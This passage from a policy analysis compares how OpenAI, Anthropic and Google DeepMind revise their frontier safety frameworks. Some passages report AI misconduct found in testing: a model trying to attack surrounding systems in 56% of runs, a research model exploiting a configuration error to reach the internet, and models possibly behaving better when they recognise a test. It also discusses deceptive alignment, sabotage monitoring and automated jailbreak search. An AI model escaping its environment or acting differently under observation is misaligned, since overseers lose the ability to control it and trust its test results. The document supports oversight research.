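Version 2 also ties revision to an event rather than a date. OpenAI stated that it had no model at the Critical level and that it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". This is weaker than a promise, but OpenAI had a practical reason to expect an update. Version 2 includes several pages on the security and safeguards that a High model might need. For a Critical model, it only requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security, and the update was the obvious place to do that.

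On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (acting through software tools).

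Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework because it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current one. After a briefing for reporters, Axios described this as "rewriting" the framework. OpenAI gave no date for the new text but said it intended to involve outside organisations, which version 2 does not require for a revision.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. In a separate test, it had gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. In the same post, OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model as GPT-6 Astra 27 days after the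 first warning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests, is dated 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the launch called Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

The text in force throughout was almost certainly version 2. Both posts use version 2's wording for the threshold, "many hardened real-world critical systems", rather than the beta's, and the link to the framework in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* leads to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI had reworded the threshold it applied to Astra only 16 months earlier, so Axios's description of most of the framework as dating from 2023 is true of its general design but not of this threshold. Astra would have been harder to classify under the beta's wording, because finding flaws in a browser and an operating system is far from finding them in all software. The alternative test, carrying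 out new kinds of attack from start to finish, was the same in both versions. The 2025 revision improved the first test by giving OpenAI a threshold that a real model could be shown to have crossed.

The update OpenAI had expected to make first did not come first. It is less clear whether OpenAI kept the rule about halting development. The company did slow down considerably. It had already stopped some of its most advanced training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and it then held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Some smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls. If "halt further development" means that all work stops until the safeguards are specified, OpenAI would have needed to specify them by 7 August, or at the latest when it became convinced that the model was Critical. Version 2 does not say where OpenAI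 must specify them or whether they must be public, so an internal document would be enough. It is also unclear whether "cannot rule out" triggers the rule. The Frontier Governance Framework says OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold in such cases "out of an abundance of caution".

The safeguards were substantial. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face breach, in which a model facing very hard tasks could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual protections, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and a model that recognises a test may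 behave better in it than elsewhere. Still, they are evidence that the company tightened its practice quickly, without waiting to rewrite its framework.

Without the update, there was no standard fixed in advance. OpenAI worked out what a Critical model needs in the same weeks in which it was preparing one for sale, and the people who set the requirements also judged whether Astra met them. Outsiders had no earlier statement of the requirements to compare the safeguards with. Section 4.4 of version 2, where the expectation appears, would have prevented this if OpenAI had written it as a condition that no Critical model may be released to the public until the framework contains safeguards for that level. In August 2026 such a rule would have delayed Astra and might also have led to a hurried revision. It would have helped most earlier, by giving OpenAI a reason to write the Critical safeguards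 in 2025, when no launch depended on them.

Astra also complicates the label "event-triggered". OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were part of a general tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the breach. Version 2 did not require a revision after an incident like Hugging Face. The approach of a Critical model, however, was an event that OpenAI had named 16 months earlier. So the 18 August announcement was partly the late fulfilment of a stated expectation and partly an ad hoc decision.

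As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still uses the three risk areas of version 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its findings that both new models are Critical in cybersecurity and that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released model rated High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI had therefore released at least three Critical models under a framework it had expected to update before releasing the first. Version 2 requires only strong security for models rated High in self-improvement. OpenAI added closer monitoring and alignment checks, which Mowshowitz welcomed but did not expect to be enough if they were ever really needed.

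Meanwhile, OpenAI has kept changing its safeguards outside the framework. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its protections during research, internal use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company had again paused the training and testing of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and it now requires models to pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. One would expect to find such rules in a safety framework. Until OpenAI adds them to its own, the leadership can drop them without revising it, and readers of version 2 will have an outdated picture of the company's practices.

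### The Frontier Governance Framework

The seventh section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers changes to the framework. The California and European Union laws behind the framework require regular review, so OpenAI wrote a fuller review procedure for it than for the Preparedness Framework.

Proposals for updates may come from the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material updates go "for oversight" to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company responsible for OpenAI's models in the EU. The text does not require either body's approval. OpenAI publishes a changelog with its reasons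 within 30 days of the update.

Separately, OpenAI must complete an assessment at least once every 12 months, counted from the dates the California act and the EU's code of practice took effect. The Preparedness Framework's clause is less clear on this point, because the start of its year has to be inferred. California's act took effect on 1 January 2026, so the first assessment under it is due by the start of 2027. The assessment covers whether the framework is adequate and, for the EU code, whether OpenAI has followed it. If OpenAI finds that it has not followed the framework, it must draw up and carry out a plan to correct this.

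When deciding whether to conduct an assessment, the legal department also considers changes in the law, new model abilities, better safeguards and incidents elsewhere in the industry. A new ability and a major incident both emerged in the summer of 2026, but OpenAI's August posts about Astra did not mention an assessment. The department only has to weigh these factors, so it may have done so and decided to wait.

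This procedure is clearly better than the single sentence in version 2, but it has gaps. The 30 days run from the update, so the procedure requires no advance notice, and a loosened rule can be in force for a month before outsiders read the reasons for it. The duty to publish covers material updates but not assessments, so a finding of "no change needed" can go unpublished, as it did in April 2026. OpenAI may also still revise the text at any time.

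The division between the two documents matters more. The changelog and board presentations apply only to the Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI defines its "own approach" to the most serious risks, including where it goes beyond the law, in the older Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release. OpenAI could therefore change its rules on release decisions by revising the Preparedness Framework, without using the procedure in section 7. Lawyers would need to determine whether the law would treat that as a change to the Frontier Governance Framework.

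Oddly, keeping two documents has also put persuasion back in a document that OpenAI has to reassess every year. The Frontier Governance Framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of its four risk categories, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has not really changed its mind, though. It calls its approach exploratory, sets no graded levels for this risk as it does for the other three, and still thinks monitoring after release is the best remedy.

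Someone also has to carry out these reviews. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biology and cyber. TNW points out that this puts the analysis close to the engineers who build the models, which may well improve each assessment. But a review of the whole framework also has to find faults that lie between areas. For example, the disputed sentence about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned how cyber ability combines with autonomy, and a specialist in either could have missed it. The head of preparedness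 can still propose updates under the Frontier Governance Framework, but Dylan Scandinaro, who ran preparedness until the summer, now works on the implications of self-improving AI.

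## Anthropic: frequent revision of the policy and scheduled reports on risk

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, compared with two versions of OpenAI's framework. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has never promised to re-examine the whole of its "living document" by a set date. Since February 2026, however, it has had a timetable for publishing reports on the risks of its models.

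### Who can change the policy, and when

The rules for approving changes to the policy have barely changed since 2023. Version 1.0 required the board to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors. Versions 2.2 and 3.4 keep this requirement and specify that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's board does not have to approve a revision before it takes effect.

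The rules on timing have changed more. GovAI counts regular updating among the procedural commitments of version 1.0, but that version set no interval. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a stronger set of safeguards. This requirement is missing from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company now promises to "continually update" the policy as it learns, and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes updates "as needed". Anthropic also promises to review its own implementation "regularly" and has kept the roughly yearly outside check on procedure, but neither review has to assess whether the thresholds are set at the right level.

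Outsiders may also get less notice of changes. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a new text before the changes took effect, but version 3.4 allows it to publish on the same day.

### Nine versions in under three years

| Version | Date | Days since last version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version | – |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Adds a threshold for AI research and new internal reports; doubles the testing interval; stops treating early signs of autonomy as a trigger for stronger safeguards | Mixed |
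| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define each level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Excludes more kinds of insider from a security standard | Loosening |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Drops the unilateral pledge to pause; adds Risk Reports and a Roadmap | Mixed, with the central pledge loosened |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Defines the AI research threshold more closely | Mostly clarification |
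| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightening |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Rewords the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons; changes when a single model needs its own analysis | Mixed |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Narrows the AI research threshold; guarantees fewer staff the unredacted reports; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mixed, mostly loosening |

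Three of the eight intervals lasted more than five months and the other five lasted about six weeks or less, so the average of 128 days is misleading. Anthropic revised the policy four times in the 134 days after version 3.0, as one might expect after a complete rewrite. Version 3.4 was still the current text when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

Version 2.2 is the shortest revision and has the most awkward timing. Before it, the only insiders that the third level of Anthropic's security standard did not cover were highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days later, on 22 May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied this level of the standard.

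Anthropic argued that the biological threat at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak (a trick that makes a model ignore its restrictions) is more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. This argument may well be right, but Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion at any time since 2023 and did so the week before the rule would first have applied. Nobody outside the company knows whether it could have met the older wording. A three-month notice period would have kept that wording in force for the launch.

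Version 2.1, released seven weeks before the same launch, dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each level by the time it was developing models at the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. In place of the promise, it accepted a duty to reconsider all thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Claude Opus 4 triggered that duty, and the next version of the policy appeared nine months later. Anthropic may have held the review promptly and changed nothing, but as with OpenAI's annual review, outsiders can't tell.

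The rewording in version 3.3 is hard to classify because it raised the capability a model needs to cross the threshold but lowered the level of harm required. The earlier threshold concerned models that could significantly help expert teams build weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new one requires a model that can replace a world-leading specialist, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. In October 2026, a companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, still used the old description.

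### The late tests of 2024

With version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the policy in its first year. It admitted four shortfalls:

- It had finished its latest evaluations, or tests for dangerous abilities, three days after the three-month interval in version 1.0 had run out.
- It had replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without revising the policy, which an ambiguous passage might have required.
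- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, the tests could not establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required between a tested model and a threshold.

Anthropic judged that the risk from all four was minimal.

Version 2.0 doubled the interval. Anthropic would now run a full assessment after six months' worth of improvements made after a model's main training, or after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic said that the three-month cycle had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods, and that the three extra days had produced better tests.

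The other shortfalls somewhat support this explanation, because a hurried team is likely to skip techniques that take time. An accurate test three days late is also better than one that is on time but underestimates the model. Anthropic also reported the delay, which outsiders would probably never have noticed.

But a three-day delay would normally justify a grace period of a week or two, and Anthropic allowed itself three more months. It could instead have kept a short test every three months and added a thorough one every six. It also dropped the sixfold margin, saying that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. In two of the four cases, then, it responded to a missed requirement by relaxing or removing it.

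Learning is still the better explanation, mainly because the fourfold limit stayed in place and would force a new test after any large jump. The weakness is that Anthropic's staff missed the deadline and then diagnosed the cause and proposed the remedy themselves. An outside reviewer with access to the tests could have judged whether the staff needed six months or only another week.

### What version 3.0 replaced

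Until February 2026, the policy was built around a promise about Anthropic's own conduct. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, at the threshold for automated research, the policy recommends that every developer make a strong argument that hostile states could not steal the model and that no employee, including the chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans for that threshold include keeping central records of all critical development work and having AI search them for signs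 of sabotage. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever its competitors do, but it will not commit to following the recommendations on its own.

The company's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In July 2026, Anthropic still wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

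A conditional version of the pledge remains in an appendix. Anthropic will delay development and release as needed if it has a model past the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. Competitors rarely disclose enough, so these duties are unlikely to force a delay often.

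Version 3.0 also added some constraints. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to proceed in light of a Risk Report, but the board and the Trust must both approve if the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that competitors would create the danger anyway. This requirement partly addresses GovAI's worry about such arguments.

### The dispute over the dropped pledge

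Holden Karnofsky, the lead author of version 3.0, had pushed for the change inside Anthropic for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The company had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

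Critics object that people had relied on the pledge. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including the one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous, and asks how much the company had benefited from people who believed them. In a second essay on the new version, Mowshowitz writes that many people had based important decisions on the broken promises. For instance, a researcher who turned down another employer because of the pledge cannot easily undo that choice. Anthropic is in the same position as the government in the time inconsistency problem.

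Karnofsky is right about the text, since anyone who read the policy closely knew that the board could change it. However, a company that presents a rule as a public commitment invites people to treat it as more than a current intention. Mowshowitz's complaint therefore has merit even if Anthropic followed its own rules for amending the policy.

GovAI welcomed Anthropic's honesty but feared that other developers would follow its example. This concern matters more because policies of this kind have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

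The evidence on Anthropic's motive is mixed. A year of internal advocacy suggests that Anthropic did not rewrite the policy to let one launch go ahead. On the other hand, its models were approaching the old thresholds. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. This could be evidence that the thresholds were badly designed or that they were about to become burdensome, and both were probably true.

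The long preparation makes the lack of notice harder to defend. Karnofsky must have begun pushing for the change around the start of 2025, before Anthropic issued versions 2.1 and 2.2, which still contained the pledge. Anthropic then released version 3.0 on the day it took effect, although publishing a draft three months earlier would have had few drawbacks.

### Risk Reports every three to six months

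Anthropic began writing risk reports before version 3.0 of its policy required them regularly. In 2025, it wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, partly to test a process for internal and external review. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a similar report for every future model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

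Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. The report covers all publicly released models, as well as models used inside the company that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Anthropic must describe each threat, the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must also report Roadmap goals it missed and noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report.

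Anthropic has met the timetable so far. It published the first report in February 2026 with version 3.0, and the second on 14 August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That was about ten days before the six-month deadline. The third is due by mid-February 2027.

ai.rud.is found that Anthropic's second report raised the rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had also revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. Mowshowitz had doubted that periodic reports would be worth much, but concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this was wrong, because Anthropic was disclosing alarming things that it did not have to disclose. Anthropic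 might have disclosed the gap without a schedule, but the duty to report set a date by which it had to either disclose the gap or knowingly omit it.

Outside reviewers have also changed what Anthropic says about risk. In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. When METR published its original and updated reviews on 8 May, it expected Anthropic to amend the public report. By August, Anthropic had changed its rating to "low". But outside review takes time. METR's review of the August report came out twelve weeks later, on 5 November, and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July.

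Anthropic can still adjust the rules shortly before a report is due. Version 3.4, dated 8 July, let a report describe the company's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the August report used all 30 days. Anthropic said staff could meet a higher standard if they did not have to add recent developments at short notice, much as it had argued in 2024 for a longer testing interval. The same revision guaranteed the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, instead of to everyone with regular clearance. This change matters more than the 30 days because staff are among the few people who can tell whether a public version is misleading.

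Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, which discusses the reworded thresholds, the coverage date and the rules on redaction. Under the fixed cycle, Anthropic must therefore account for its ad hoc revisions at least twice a year, though only after they take effect.

### Reports between the scheduled ones

Anthropic must also analyse risks between scheduled Risk Reports, since it could develop a dangerous model soon after publishing one. Under version 3.3 of its policy and later versions, it must publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or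 automated research.

The first large test came before version 3.3, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of outside partners. In a separate risk report on the model, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models, and said that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Smith's machine-written summary of a post on the forum LessWrong relays an allegation that Anthropic nevertheless failed to publish the discussion that version 3.0 required. The allegation is weakly sourced, and it depends partly on whether giving a model to selected partners counts as releasing it publicly, which the clause did not make clear.

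Under version 3.3, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which it called the most capable model it had trained, and a more restricted configuration, Claude Fable 5. It reported its policy evaluations in the system card for both, as the policy allows. The August report then covered Mythos 5 in more detail, along with an unreleased system called Model 2.

### The Roadmap's dated goals

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of safety projects, most with target dates. Anthropic describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. It also promises to try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it missed it. The table lists the main goals as of the 19 October 2026 update.

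| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report on data retention | Spring 2026 | Completed 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Prototype of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Postponed, then "broadly achieved" |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Checks that training follows Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
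| Automated search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Monitoring of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

The search for jailbreaks is the clearest success, because Anthropic had defined the test in advance. In February 2026, it set out to build an automated system at least as good at breaking its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding, but it finished 87 days early. Anthropic compared the system with human submissions on eight questions and three generations of filters. It reports that the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied the other, taking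 one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks or months.

The secure research environment went less well. Ten days before the first deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to free resources for broader security improvements that it thought would increase safety sooner. In October it counted the project as broadly achieved, although it had not focused on physical security controls to match the prototype. The choice of priorities may have been sensible, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether it caused the delay or whether Anthropic would have missed the deadline anyway.

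Anthropic retired the goal on Claude's Constitution, its statement of how its models should behave, 18 days after the target date it had listed in May. It had kept the public text current and reported on how well its models followed it, but it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped running a routine check of its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which is a sensible reason to drop it. Anthropic has not yet replaced the goal, so the October Roadmap contains no dated goal for alignment.

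In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic dates each change, gives a reason and preserves the old wording, so readers can follow all this. It even recorded the correction of a mistyped date. Few of the changelogs that Zhu examined would let a reader trace a retreat from a commitment so easily.

### A threshold met between reports

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had judged with some uncertainty that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

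One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. This is a demanding standard because progress compounds. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means fitting two years of growth into one, so it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that AI's contribution to research caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

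Anthropic had narrowed this definition twice since February. Readers could take version 3.0 to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which is easier to reach, and version 3.1 ruled out that reading. Version 3.4 excluded cases where AI speeds up research dramatically but overall progress stays level because something else slows it down. Anthropic said it wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to put into words. Both edits are defensible, but the second came one week before the date of the model assessment in the August report.

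Anthropic put the acceleration for that date at less than a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the unredacted report that it was 1.97, which would make the growth in the example above about 76 times instead of 81. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

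It is unclear what the November decision obliges Anthropic to do. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model past the threshold, and the 30-day duty applies to a model that Anthropic already uses internally. But the decision was about a trend and relied on models still to come. No clause requires Anthropic to announce such a decision. It disclosed this one in a financial filing, and two days later Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

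Anthropic also made the decision before some of its planned safeguards were in place. It had expected that it might reach this point as early as the beginning of 2027, with most of its Roadmap goals complete by then. Its monitoring of all critical AI development, which it treats as a central protection at this threshold, was not due until 1 January, seven weeks after the filing. Declaring the threshold met based on forecasts at least gave the company some warning, because if it had waited for test results, it would have acted only after the faster research had happened.

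On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had given up its unilateral pledge to pause nine months earlier. Apart from the two conditional cases in its appendix, version 3.4 of the policy leaves such a pause to the company's discretion, and it sets no test that Anthropic must pass before ending one.

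## Google DeepMind: periodic review and successive versions

Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework at more even intervals than OpenAI or Anthropic, although it did not commit to a review interval for the first 16 months. Its website lists four versions, dated 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026, which are 263, 230 and 207 days apart. OpenAI took 16 months to make its only revision, and Anthropic's gaps range from 27 to 392 days. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*, found that version 3.1 was still the newest on 23 September 2026, and no later version appears to have come out by early December.

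### The wording on review

| Version | Days since last version | Wording | Interval | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | – | "reviewed periodically" | None | None |
| 2.0 | 263 | "We will review the Framework periodically" | None | None |
| 3.0 | 230 | "updated at least once a year" | One year | Yes |
| 3.1 | 207 | "reviewed at least once a year" | One year | Yes |

Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* also said that the company would publish "substantive revisions as appropriate", and version 2.0 repeated this. Neither version gave a date for these revisions.

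Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) introduced both the yearly interval and the trigger. A dangerous new model sets off the trigger only if it also gives Google reason to doubt the framework or the company's adherence to it. Google also described the review process for the first time. The company assesses whether the framework is still appropriate, using evidence such as test results and outside research, and whether it has followed the framework. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for a similar assessment, so Google may have promised yearly reviews more because of the law than because of its own habits.

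Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced "updated" with "reviewed". The old wording, read strictly, required a new text by 22 September 2026, and version 3.1 met that deadline 158 days early. The new wording requires only a review by 17 April 2027, if the year runs from publication, and does not oblige Google to publish anything afterwards. It describes the process more accurately but slightly loosens the requirement, and Google did not record the change in the changelog. In March 2025, by contrast, Google logged the correction of a single web link in version 2.0.

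### The aim for early 2025

The one date Google set in 2024 was for implementing the framework, not for reviewing it. Version 1.0 gave a target of early 2025, and Dragan and colleagues used the words "fully implemented" for this target in the launch announcement. On 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) reported that the company had implemented the framework in its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0.

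Google reported implementing version 1.0 on time, but did not say it had fully implemented it. Full implementation would have meant having tests that gave early warning of every threshold, running them on schedule, and writing a response plan whenever a model passed them. Google did not publish a check of whether it had done these things. It also replaced version 1.0 the same day it reported implementing it, and dropped the testing schedule.

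### What each revision changed

Google published an itemised changelog only with version 3.1, so the table relies on a comparison of the texts. Anthropic posts a redline beside each of its latest versions, while Google DeepMind lists only the full documents.

| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Recommends a security level for every misuse threshold | Tightening |
| 2.0 | Requires an approved safety case before general release at every misuse threshold | Tightening |
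| 2.0 | Adds deceptive alignment, the risk of an AI system deliberately undermining human control | Tightening |
| 2.0 | Extends biology to chemical, radiological and nuclear threats; drops the separate threshold for helping experts create new biological threats | Mixed |
| 2.0 | Removes the autonomy threshold | Loosening |
| 2.0 | Replaces the testing schedule with "regularly" | Loosening |
| 2.0 | Weakens the passage on pausing | Loosening |
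| 3.0 | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Tightening |
| 3.0 | Requires safety cases for large internal deployments of models that speed up AI research | Tightening |
| 3.0 | Promises a yearly update | Tightening |
| 3.0 | Drops the threshold for automated cyberattacks on weakly defended organisations | Loosening |
| 3.0 | Calls the misalignment levels illustrative | Loosening |
| 3.0 | Removes the passage on pausing and the names of the reviewing councils | Loosening |
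| 3.1 | Adds "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm | Tightening |
| 3.1 | Recommends stronger security at the misuse thresholds | Tightening |
| 3.1 | Lets Google reset an alert threshold after a model reaches it | Loosening |
| 3.1 | Promises a yearly review instead of an update | Slight loosening |
| 3.1 | Adds a glossary and more detail on risk management | Neither |

In the forum post *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an early critic hoped that the company had rushed version 1.0 out before the Seoul summit and would soon follow it with something stronger. Google ended version 1.0 with a list of issues to address later, including misaligned AI, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and how to match safeguards to thresholds. It made progress on all three in version 2.0, less than nine months later. This is good evidence that Google was working through known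 gaps rather than reacting to a particular launch. Version 2.0 ends with a similar list, but versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not, so outsiders can no longer compare a revision with Google's stated plans.

Google DeepMind attributed version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) to its work with outside experts and its experience applying the framework. It announced three main changes, all of which tightened the framework, but did not mention the weaker language on pausing. In version 1.0, if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, Google "would" pause deployment or development or add protocols such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, the response "may" include a pause, and version 3.0 doesn't mention one. Google still has to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing a model that has crossed a misuse threshold, but it may continue developing the model without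 the safeguards against misuse.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades AI companies, called on Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". It made similar criticisms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Version 1.0 of Google's framework included an autonomy threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves. Google removed it in version 2.0, explaining in a footnote that the section on deceptive alignment now covered most of the advanced risk. Version 3.0 described the deceptive alignment levels as "illustrative only" and gave no criteria for accepting the risk. As a result, the risk previously covered by the autonomy threshold had no binding threshold of its own from September 2025 to April 2026. In version 3.1, Google made the lower of these two levels a tracked level with required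 risk assessments. It dropped the higher level, which covered models whose reasoning can no longer be monitored well enough to rule out a loss of control.

Google also changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 1.0, a model met the threshold if it "could" significantly accelerate research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0, a model met it if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with a doubling as the example. Since version 3.0, a model must already have been used to accelerate progress substantially, and the framework gives no example figure. Past use is easier to check against the company's own records, and Google keeps a separate alert threshold to provide warning. But read literally, the current definition is met only after the acceleration has happened.

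The difference matters now that AI does much of the work in AI research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although the model was automating some parts of the work. That finding is directly relevant to the current threshold, but it would not have settled the version 1.0 question of what the model could do if Google deployed it widely.

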